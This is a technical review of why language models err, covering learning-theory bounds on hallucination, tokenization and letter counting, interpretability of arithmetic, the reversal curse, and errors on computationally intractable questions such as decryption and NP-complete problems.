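Kalai and Vempala's argument justifies letting a model consult a database of facts when it writes, even if the database contains only the training data. Such a database can't supply a title that the training data lacks. If missing titles were the main problem, the database would do little more than show the model when to decline to give a title.

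If the main problem is storage, however, the database solves most of it. At 100 bytes each, 100 million titles take up 10 gigabytes and fit easily on an ordinary disk. The database needs only one mention of a title to create an entry, whereas a model may need many repetitions to learn it. The database also keeps similar records separate. But it would contain nothing about unreported lunches, and a calibrated model would still have to make them up.

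A model can stop inventing references and remain calibrated, provided that the missing mass is small. Kalai and Vempala therefore suggest that changes to pretraining might fix the problem without any post-training.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a related remedy. Their tool looks up a paper's record from an identifier or title, and the model then revises its first answer to match. This raised the share of fully correct records from 50.9% to 78.3%. The result probably overstates the improvement, since the researchers also used the tool to build part of the answer key. The tool also draws on live databases, which include papers missing from the models' training data. In the study of links, a tool that let models check their own links reduced the share of dead links to below 1%.

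A database built from training text would also contain that text's errors. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already have entries in Google Scholar. Publishers' records are therefore a safer basis for such a database than the reference lists of recent papers.

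## Why do models get rule-governed questions wrong?

Language models make mistakes with sums, spelling and simple inferences, even though the singleton bound doesn't apply to these questions and a short rule takes up little storage. A database can supply a title that a model failed to store, but it is little help when the model has to work out the answer.

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on rule-governed questions to poor models, and a model can be poor in two ways. Its model class may be unable to express the rule. In their example, a classifier that can only draw a straight line must separate valid points inside a circle from invalid points outside it, and it misclassifies many points wherever the line goes. Alternatively, the class may contain a model that follows the rule, but training produced a different one.

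The small network that never learned x³ + xy² + y in clock arithmetic probably failed because of how it was trained. It could memorise up to 95% of the table, so it almost certainly had enough parameters to represent the rest. A developer can fix this kind of failure by changing the training method or the data. If the model class can't express the rule, only a different architecture will help.

### The lowest error a model class can reach

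Kalai and colleagues use a quantity from agnostic learning to measure how far a model class falls short of a rule. This branch of learning theory doesn't assume that any of the available classifiers is correct.

Let G be the family of all validity classifiers that one model class can produce, with any parameters and any probability threshold for the label "valid". Then opt(G) is the lowest validity classification error in the family:

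opt(G) = min over g in G of Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here x is a random example from the validity test and f(x) is its correct label. Whichever model training produces, its classifier belongs to G, so its classification error is at least opt(G). Substituting this into the general inequality of the 2025 paper gives

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Suppose the best classifier in a class mislabels 15% of the test, and every prompt has one valid response and 999 wrong ones. Then any calibrated model in that class gives a wrong response at least 29.9% of the time.

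The value of opt(G) doesn't depend on the number of training examples. More data can only help training choose a better model from those already in the class. For arbitrary facts, however, a larger corpus usually leaves out fewer facts, so the lowest possible error rate falls.

Nobody can calculate opt(G) for a large language model, because that would mean trying every setting of billions of parameters. But a single model that does well on the test shows that opt(G) is low for its class. Failures are weaker evidence that opt(G) is high, since the class might contain a better model that nobody has found.

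### Questions with one right answer

The bound above is uninformative for yes-or-no questions. Each has one valid and one wrong response, so the middle term is 1. The first term is at most 1 because a classifier that labels everything invalid is wrong on only half of the test.

Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result, Theorem 3, for prompts with exactly one valid response. If every prompt has at least C possible answers, including the right one, then

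err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

The factor in front of opt(G) is 1 for two choices, 1.5 for four and 1.995 for 365.

The proof uses a threshold picked at random between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels a response valid if the model's probability for that response is above the threshold. The chance that the classifier labels a response valid therefore equals the model's probability for it. For example, if the model's probability for a response is 0.7, the classifier labels it valid 70% of the time.

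Half of the test consists of right answers. The classifier mislabels each one with probability one minus the model's probability for that answer, which is the model's chance of getting the prompt wrong. Averaged over all prompts, this half adds ½ × err to the classification error.

The other half consists of randomly chosen wrong answers, and the classifier mislabels each one with the probability that the model assigns to it. For any prompt, these probabilities add up to the model's chance of answering wrongly. There are at least C − 1 wrong answers, so their average probability is at most that chance divided by C − 1. This half therefore adds at most ½ × err/(C − 1) to the classifier's error rate.

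Together, the two halves give an average classification error of at most

½ × err × (1 + 1/(C − 1)) = err × C / (2(C − 1))

Every threshold gives a classifier in G, so this average can't be lower than opt(G). Rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

Suppose a model answering a four-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each wrong answer 0.1. A classifier that labels each answer correct with the probability the model gives it will mislabel the right answer with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. If it is tested on the right answer half the time and on a random wrong answer the other half, its average error is 0.2. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 0.3, the model's error rate on the question.

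The bound has no miscalibration term because the proof averages over all thresholds, whereas δ measures a mismatch at only one. The theorem therefore also holds for post-trained models, but it covers only questions for which IDK is not a valid response.

### A model that sees only two words

The theorem gives a specific number for trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two responses, "her mind" and "his mind". Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other.

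Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after each. Its classifier therefore gives "her mind" the same label in both cases, which is correct for only one of the prompts. The same is true of "his mind". Every trigram classifier thus mislabels half of the test cases, so opt(G) is ½. With C = 2, the theorem implies that any trigram model is wrong at least half the time if the two prompts are equally common.

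If the model continues with "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", so its average error rate is one half for any q. More training sentences would only improve the model's estimate of how often "her" and "his" follow "out of". If prompts like these make up 10% of a set of two-choice questions and the class can answer all the others, opt(G) and the minimum error rate are both 5%.

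To use the pronoun, a model needs to see the previous eight words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 possible two-word contexts and 10^32 possible eight-word contexts. Nearly all the eight-word contexts are missing from any corpus, so a model that only counts words can't learn what follows them. Kalai and colleagues note that the amount of data such models need grows exponentially with the length of the context. Modern language models see long contexts and can apply what they learn from one context to similar ones, so they handle the pronoun easily.

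### Counting letters in tokens

Kalai and colleagues also apply this explanation to letter counting. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give just the number if it knew. In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

Counting letters follows a simple rule, but language models don't receive text as letters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the tokenizer learns its tokens from how often they occur. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" can be anything from four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

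To a model, the spelling of a token is close to an arbitrary fact, because nothing about the number for EEP indicates that it contains two Es. Capacity shouldn't be the obstacle to learning spellings. The spellings of 200,000 tokens with five letters each come to about five million bits, or less than two million parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. But models have to learn spellings from text that spells words out, which ordinary text rarely does, and small models in particular learn them badly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that models with about 3 billion parameters couldn't spell out single tokens accurately enough to be worth testing in its study of spelling, so it used models with about 7 billion instead.

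Letter counting combines a table of spellings with a rule for counting, and a model can fail at either. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, counts the Ds reliably by spelling the word letter by letter and then checking each letter. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming that the two models had similar training data. They also consider whether the question is too unlike the training text, but think that R1's success makes this the smaller factor.

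DeepSeek developed R1 by training V3's base model further, so the two share an architecture. R1's success shows that this architecture can count letters when it writes out the steps, but not whether it can do so while giving only a number, as the prompt demanded. V3's errors were a failure of training if "model class" means everything the architecture can do, but they may reflect a limit on what the architecture can express if the term covers only what it can do without intermediate text.

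### Letter tasks in 2025 and 2026

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured how tokenization affects eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to give the length of a string. With no worked examples and reasoning off, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that formed a single token and 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, the figures were 100% and 75%.

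Words with more tokens are also longer, so length might explain part of this drop. To control for length, the researchers compared English words with random strings that had the same distribution of lengths. Tokenizers have few ready-made chunks for random letters, so they split these strings into tokens of 1.9 characters on average, instead of 3.2 for the English words. Across the benchmark, 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random text showed a significant difference, and random text was easier in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were the models' main problem, the random strings should have been harder.

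Larger models did better. In the Qwen3.5 family, with four worked examples and reasoning mode off, accuracy on string length rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Reasoning mode had mixed effects. A related model, Qwen3.6-27B, correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. The hardest task was extracting the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words, which the best model did correctly 6.75% of the time.

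None of these is among the strongest current models, for which the evidence is more anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models can now say how many Rs are in "strawberry", a question models famously got wrong, but that small variations still cause errors. The examples are screenshots from November 2025, including some of ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5, and the researchers selected them from a few attempts to trip the models up. The screenshots show that such errors still occurred then, but not how often.

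The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models specifically on how many Rs are in "strawberry". If so, a model can recall the answer, as it would Einstein's birthday, without being able to count letters. Testing whether it can count them requires words that nobody has asked about before.

Spelling a word out doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the model still has to use the spelling. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces a model's reasoning as it counts the Rs in the misspelled word "strawberrry". The model spelled the word correctly, found Rs at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and gave the right total of four. But it then expressed doubt about the answer several times, and at one point it spelled out the normal word "strawberry" and wrote that it has two Rs.

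### How models add

A model can answer familiar sums correctly by using either a rule or a memorised table, so researchers have to look inside it to find out which it uses. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for four models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token, and kept only those the model completed correctly.

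The researchers located the relevant parts of the network by replacing a single component's activity on one prompt with its activity on a different prompt, then measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, mattered, as did most of the layers of neurons. With everything else fixed at its average activity, these parts retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

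Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features of a single operand, such as whether it was even. For each operation, an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to such a pattern.

Such patterns can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. For example, the numbers between 150 and 180 that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178. Another pattern that favours results between 140 and 165 would leave only 158, the answer to 226 − 68. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the calculations that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other patterns still supported the right answer.

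They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table. The models can't have a neuron for each entry in such a table, because about half a million additions have a total of at most 1,000. But the heuristics don't guarantee a right answer. On calculations that the model got wrong, it didn't lack relevant neurons, but together they raised the score of the right answer slightly less than on calculations it got right.

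Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. The patterns accumulated gradually, with no sign of the sudden change from memorising to generalising that occurs in small networks trained only on equations. But the earliest version they examined was already good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any earlier change.

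Other researchers find more structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, like adding hours on a clock face. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for each digit of the result. Intervening on one group changed its digit and left the others largely unchanged, and the paper argues that this organization is more than a collection of heuristics.

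A model may use one such mechanism for several kinds of question. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), citing Feucht and others, reports that the same model also uses this mechanism for weekdays and times of day, and represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. According to the paper, this algorithm is general and reliable and should handle unseen examples.

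These periods all divide 100, so the circles fix the last two digits of a sum but can't distinguish 158 from 258. The model needs another source for the hundreds. A helix could provide one, since position along its axis can represent size.

The heuristics and the circles may partly describe the same thing. A neuron active for every result ending in 8 follows a circle with a period of 10, and a neuron active between 150 and 180 gives a rough position along the axis. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

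Anthropic's researchers found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model adds with the help of features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it favours outputs that end in 5. Column addition on paper uses the same small table of digit pairs. The question is whether the model combines the entries reliably, including the carries.

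Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use a method that replaces part of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successful cases.

### What survives when memorised text is removed

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) altered a model's parameters to suppress text it had memorised word for word. They then tested which other abilities got worse.

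Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when a parameter changes. The loss on a memorised passage is sensitive to changes in particular directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts share keep a high average curvature. The researchers therefore removed the directions with low average curvature from three layers of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

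| Task | Share of original accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic thus declined more than factual recall, although its answers follow from a rule. In one word problem about sheep, the altered model wrote the same steps as the original but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on a set of difficult mathematics questions but barely changed on computer science questions from the same benchmark.

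Merullo and colleagues' findings show that arithmetic in this model relies on narrowly used parts, whereas logical reasoning relies on parts that many tasks share. The findings don't establish that the model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that precise calculation may depend on specialised structure that few other texts use, such as the helix, and removing directions with low average curvature would damage that structure too.

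These arithmetic experiments all study models that answer directly. A model that writes out a long calculation step by step, or calls a calculator, depends less on this mechanism. The findings also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models receive several digits as one token, and that models with one token per digit might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits. However, *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate groups of neurons for each digit under different ways of splitting numbers into tokens.

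### The reversal curse

A model may also fail to draw a single, simple inference. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the original experiment. The researchers had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities and paired them at random, so that the model being trained couldn't have learned the answers earlier. For some celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description came first. After training, when the model was given the description of a celebrity from the name-first group, it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

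These facts are arbitrary because the pairings are random, but the training data determine the answers to the reversed questions. The singleton bound therefore doesn't cover those questions, yet the models did as badly on them as they would on unseen birthdays.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and the rest are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order, and a fact that appears once always does. Among facts that can be stated in either order, a high singleton rate therefore means that the corpus contains many that a model may be able to recall in only one direction.

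The cause seems to be that a model trained to predict the next word practises producing the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which is trained this way, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. On one reversed task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was always wrong. Changing Llama's training method raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points, so the architecture can express the reversed facts and the original failure came from the training.

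*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. If the model learns a relation only in the forward direction, it scores the right answer to the reversed question exactly the same as the wrong ones. This agrees with the original finding that the right name was no more likely than a random one.

Several training methods reduce the problem. Golovneva and colleagues train on each text in both its normal order and reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions than models given standard training with the same amount of computation. Other methods hide words in the middle of a text and train the model to restore them from the text on both sides.

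These methods don't necessarily teach the inference. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of training with hidden words on four tests of reversal. Accuracy on reversed questions improved only if training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that comes first in the original statement. Their measurements suggest that the successful models stored the forward and reversed versions of a fact as separate entries, rather than in one form that works in both directions.

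On that reading, the models get the reversed question right because training has given them a second fact to memorise. A rule for inverting statements would take less storage and work even for facts that appear in only one order, but it would need to distinguish statements that can be inverted from those that can't. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", and that a test has to specify the correct inverse relation. For example, if Ann is Ben's mother, then Ben is Ann's child, not her mother.

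## What errors come from questions that are too hard to compute?

Most of the rules discussed so far are short and quick to apply, so a better model could get the answers right. Other questions have definite answers that no known method can find in a feasible time. A model that answers these computationally intractable questions will usually be wrong, regardless of its architecture or how much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages.

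### Decrypting without the key

Two people who share a secret key can scramble a message into a ciphertext and later recover the message. If the encryption is secure, someone without the key can't decrypt a ciphertext in a feasible time, or even tell a correct decryption from a wrong one much better than chance.

In the example, each training document pairs the prompt "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a ciphertext, with the correct message. The messages come uniformly at random from a set M, and the key appears nowhere. IDK counts as a valid response, although it never appears in the training text.

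Half of the validity test pairs ciphertexts with their true messages, and the other half pairs them with random wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier β-breaks the encryption if it mislabels at most (1 − β)/2 of the test. At β = 0 the limit is half the test, which is what tossing a coin mislabels on average. At β = 0.01 the limit is 49.5%, and at β = 1 the classifier can make no mistakes.

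Suppose the classifier made from a language model doesn't β-break the encryption. Its classification error is then above (1 − β)/2, and twice this error is above 1 − β. Each prompt has two valid responses, the message and IDK, and |M| − 1 wrong ones. Inserting these values into the general inequality of the 2025 paper gives what Kalai and colleagues call Observation 2:

err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

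If the messages are 128 bits long, there are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the term with |M| is about 6 × 10^−39. If the classifier doesn't reach β = 0.01, then

err ≥ 0.99 − δ

A calibrated model is therefore wrong at least 99% of the time. Almost every prompt in the corpus occurs only once, but the singleton bound doesn't apply because a single key determines all the answers.

A model that always answers IDK is never wrong, but its δ is 1, the maximum. The model gives IDK a probability of 1, which is above the threshold of 1/(|M| − 1) in the definition of δ, while the source gives it a probability of 0. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative. If a model answers IDK 40% of the time and otherwise picks a message at random, δ is 0.4 and the model is wrong almost 60% of the time, where the lower bound is 59%. Each additional percentage point of IDK lowers the error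 rate by one point and raises δ by 0.01.

### Why the probabilities must be easy to calculate

Security rules out only efficient attacks, so the argument needs the classifier made from the model to be efficient. This requires the probability of a response to be easy to calculate, as it is for a base model.

The calculation is much harder for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many to add up. Sampling wouldn't help either, because the threshold is about 3 × 10^−39, and estimating probabilities that small would take too many samples.

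An attacker can check a proposed decryption by running the model on the ciphertext and seeing whether it produces the same message. If the model is right with probability q, this test mislabels a share 1 − q of the true pairs and almost none of the false ones. Its overall error is about (1 − q)/2, so it q-breaks the encryption. If no efficient attack reaches β = 0.01, then no efficient model, calibrated or not, can give the right message more than about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it must be wrong or decline to answer.

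### Three ways for an answer to be out of reach

Encryption is only one of the ways in which a definite answer can be out of reach.

| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is known, but applying it takes too long | Do any of these 200 numbers add up to exactly one million? | More computing time or a faster method |
| The rule is easy to apply but hard to find from examples | Decrypting messages after seeing other messages decrypted | The key |
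| No program is right in every case | Will this computer program ever stop? | Nothing that covers every case |

In the first example, a model can have a correct method, trying every subset of the numbers, and still fail because 200 numbers have 2^200 subsets, or about 10^60. More training examples wouldn't give it any new information about the task.

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would yield a method for all of them. Most researchers believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. A small change can make a problem in P NP-complete. Deciding whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match is in P, but with three colours the problem is NP-complete.

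A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check but may be hard to find. The general inequality gives only a weak bound on errors in such cases, because it depends on how hard it is to recognise a valid answer. A model could give the right answer a slightly higher probability than any wrong one, and so classify perfectly, but still almost never produce it.

The last row concerns the halting problem. Each program either stops or doesn't, so every question of this kind has an answer, but no program can answer all of them correctly. A system could still avoid every wrong answer by running the program in question for an hour, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise answering IDK.

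### Rules that examples don't reveal

The elimination argument, which showed that 70,000 examples are enough to learn addition, does not account for the computation needed to find a rule that fits the examples. Suppose a cipher has 128-bit keys. There are then 2^128 candidate rules, and the same formula gives about 9,300 examples for an error rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence. The examples contain enough information, but a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

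Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, turned this observation into a general method by treating an eavesdropper, Eve, as a learning algorithm. In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a program for scrambling messages and keeps the information needed to unscramble them secret. Eve can use the program to generate as many examples as she likes. If she could learn the unscrambling rule from them, she could read messages sent to Alice. So if the encryption is secure, there is a short rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

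They then looked for the simplest families of rules with this property. An efficient algorithm for learning any one of three families would break the RSA cryptosystem: Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not"; finite automata, which are very simple machines; and threshold circuits of fixed depth, which resemble simplified neural networks. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and can express its hypothesis in any form.

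Letting the learner choose its examples doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov used encryption that is secure against a stronger type of attack to extend the result to learners that may ask for the answer to any input.

These results rest on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers. They also concern the worst case, in which a learner must succeed for every rule in the family and every distribution of examples, so many individual formulas may still be easy to learn.

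The results imply that a model class can contain a perfect model that no feasible training method can find. The lowest classification error in the class, opt(G), is then zero, so the bound for poor model classes is uninformative, even though every model that developers can train will do badly.

### Facts that only look arbitrary

Kearns and Valiant contrast public-key encryption with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob meet in advance and write down a long table of random bits. The table is a collection of arbitrary facts with no shorter description, so an eavesdropper, Eve, can't work out unseen entries even with unlimited computing time. A public-key system has a short rule behind it, but in practice Eve does no better against it.

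The same contrast is possible with birthdays. Goldreich and others showed in 1986 how to build functions that are determined by a short key but look random to any efficient observer without it. The construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose somebody invents a population and uses one of these keyed functions to calculate each person's birthday from their name and a 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can calculate every date, so these birthdays are systematic facts.

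Birthdays generated by a pseudorandom function are as hard to predict as real ones for an efficient learner without the key. If a learner did noticeably better on them than on truly random dates, we could tell the two populations apart by training the learner on each and measuring its errors, which would contradict the assumption that the function looks random. The proof of Theorem 2 requires independent answers, but its conclusion still holds here, apart from negligible terms, for every efficient learner whose error rate and miscalibration we can measure efficiently. For 100 million such birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound on err is again about 0.18 − δ.

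The formal measures of arbitrariness correctly describe how much information the data contain, but they don't account for the computation needed to extract it. The family of possible tables has at most 2^128 members, so its VC dimension is at most 128, not the number of people. Regularity, as the 2024 paper defines it, depends on what someone with unlimited time could infer from the corpus. Such a person could find the key, which makes r about 365 and the 2024 bound vacuous.

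An everyday example is the six-digit code in an authenticator app, which the app calculates from a stored secret and the time. A model that guesses someone's current code has a one in a million chance of being right, however many old codes it has seen. Such facts are probably rare in ordinary text.

### An argument that every model errs

Some researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable for any program, not only for calibrated models. The best-known version of this argument is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which describes the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each input string. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one input. One wrong answer among infinitely many questions is therefore enough, and IDK counts as wrong unless f gives IDK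 for that input.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Given a list of all the models in some collection, including every stage of their training, and a list of all possible questions, one can define the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
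|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, by construction | no | no | yes |

Each model in the collection disagrees with the truth at least once. If the questions allow more than two answers, the truth for each question can differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument requires a collection that a program can list. Xu and colleagues note that all existing language models belong to such a collection because their running time is bounded.

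Like the diagonal argument, the proof of Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper determines the correct answers after the model is fixed. The diagonal argument picks the missing answers to contradict the model, which shows only that errors exist. Real birthdays and the rules of arithmetic are not chosen that way. The proof of Theorem 2 draws the missing answers at random, which gives a rate of error.

The theorem implies that every model fails on some possible truth, but not necessarily on the truth about our world. For example, a program that adds correctly is right about all sums. The diagonal argument shows only that the program would be wrong in some other world, where the function for "+" isn't addition.

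Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in practice, because their formal world is part of the real one. This follows if people use a model to solve every possible kind of problem, a condition they include when they state the practical implication, but it doesn't follow for any particular set of questions.

One of their examples shows how much the argument depends on arbitrary facts. A model learns the order of a list of strings from all the comparisons among the first 2n strings, then has to compare the next two. The proof chooses the order that the model doesn't predict. The training data doesn't favour either order, so a model that tossed a coin would be right half the time if the order were random.

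In a stronger version of the diagonal argument, a single truth makes every possible model wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute that truth, since such a program would be a model that is always right. In the version for a single model, some other program can compute all the answers.

### Replies to the claim of inevitability

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable in their sense, because a system with a database and a calculator can answer IDK to everything it can't look up or calculate. Their conclusion conflicts less with that of Xu and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, because the two papers classify IDK differently. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that the diagonal argument applies to any answer it gives to a question outside its training data.

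The paper also concedes that its theorem doesn't apply if the model receives information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a program written to compute f. A model with a fixed calculator is still a program, so one could construct another f that disagrees with the combined system's answers. But the calculator removes errors on the sums that people ask about.

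Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but object to its use, pointing out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose a user picks the number 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that is wrong on every number from 20 upwards is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but the user would see an error only about once in a million questions.

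In their setting, each input has a set of acceptable outputs, and a model hallucinates if its output isn't in the set. The set is never empty. For a mathematical statement that nobody can prove or disprove from the usual axioms, an acceptable output is to say so. Their main theorem states that there is a training method that makes the probability of hallucination as small as we like, with as high a confidence as we like, for any truth and any distribution of questions. It makes these assumptions:

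- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples.

The required number of examples depends on the distribution, which nobody knows exactly. The theorem can give a number in advance only if we also know something about how long questions tend to be.

The training method memorises every answer it sees and outputs an empty string for any other question. With enough data, almost every question a user might ask has already appeared, so the missing mass used in the other bounds goes to zero. This is compatible with the 2024 bound because the singleton rate also goes to zero. Suzuki and colleagues describe the 2024 bound as a result about training data that differ in distribution from the real world, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the two distributions are the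 same.

Reaching a low error rate can require an enormous number of examples. Suppose that 99.6% of questions have at most 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, and that we want an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. The formula of Suzuki and colleagues then requires about 2 × 10^34 examples. They prove that, without further assumptions about language, every algorithm needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They conclude that a useful theory has to assume more about the structure of language, and they don't claim that practical models need this much data.

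The theorem also does not address computational hardness, because it requires training data that already contains the hard answers. For the encrypted messages, a memorising model would need to have seen most of the 2^128 ciphertexts. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practical errors come from the data or the algorithm, and they list computational complexity as one possible fault of the algorithm.

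### Do models fail on hard problems in practice?

Xu and colleagues tested their claims by asking models to list all strings of length n made from the letters a and b. There are 2^n such strings, so even writing the answer takes exponential time. Each model had three attempts and needed to succeed only once. Llama 2 succeeded up to length 2, Llama 3 up to 3, GPT-3.5 up to 5 and two versions of GPT-4 up to 6.

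All of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, failed at length 7 because they lost track of a simple list. Exponential growth can't be the reason, since the answer at that length has only 128 strings (896 characters), far less than the models could write.

The same difficulty applies to later tests, because a problem that is intractable at large sizes can be easy at small ones. *NPHardEval* (2023) contains nine tasks, each with ten levels of difficulty, in the classes P, NP-complete and NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete). In *GraphArena* (2024), a test of problems about networks, all ten models got less than 10% of the NP-complete tasks right on large networks, and they hallucinated more often as the networks grew.

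Accuracy depends on more than the complexity class. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that, controlling for graph size, accuracy generally fell as the running time of a task's best-known algorithm grew. But one model, Light-R1-32B, solved every instance of an NP-hard task and only 62% of the instances of a linear-time task. Models also did better on a classic problem than on an easier but less familiar one, which the paper attributes to the training data.

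Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, separated the effect of a problem's complexity class from the effect of its subject. They paired each of 12 NP-complete problems with a similar problem in P, such as colouring a graph with three colours and with two. Models rewrote the problems into 2,114 versions without textbook wording. Twelve other models then each wrote one program per version, which had to pass every test case.

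| Model | NP-complete problems solved | Similar problems in P solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4% | 94.4% |
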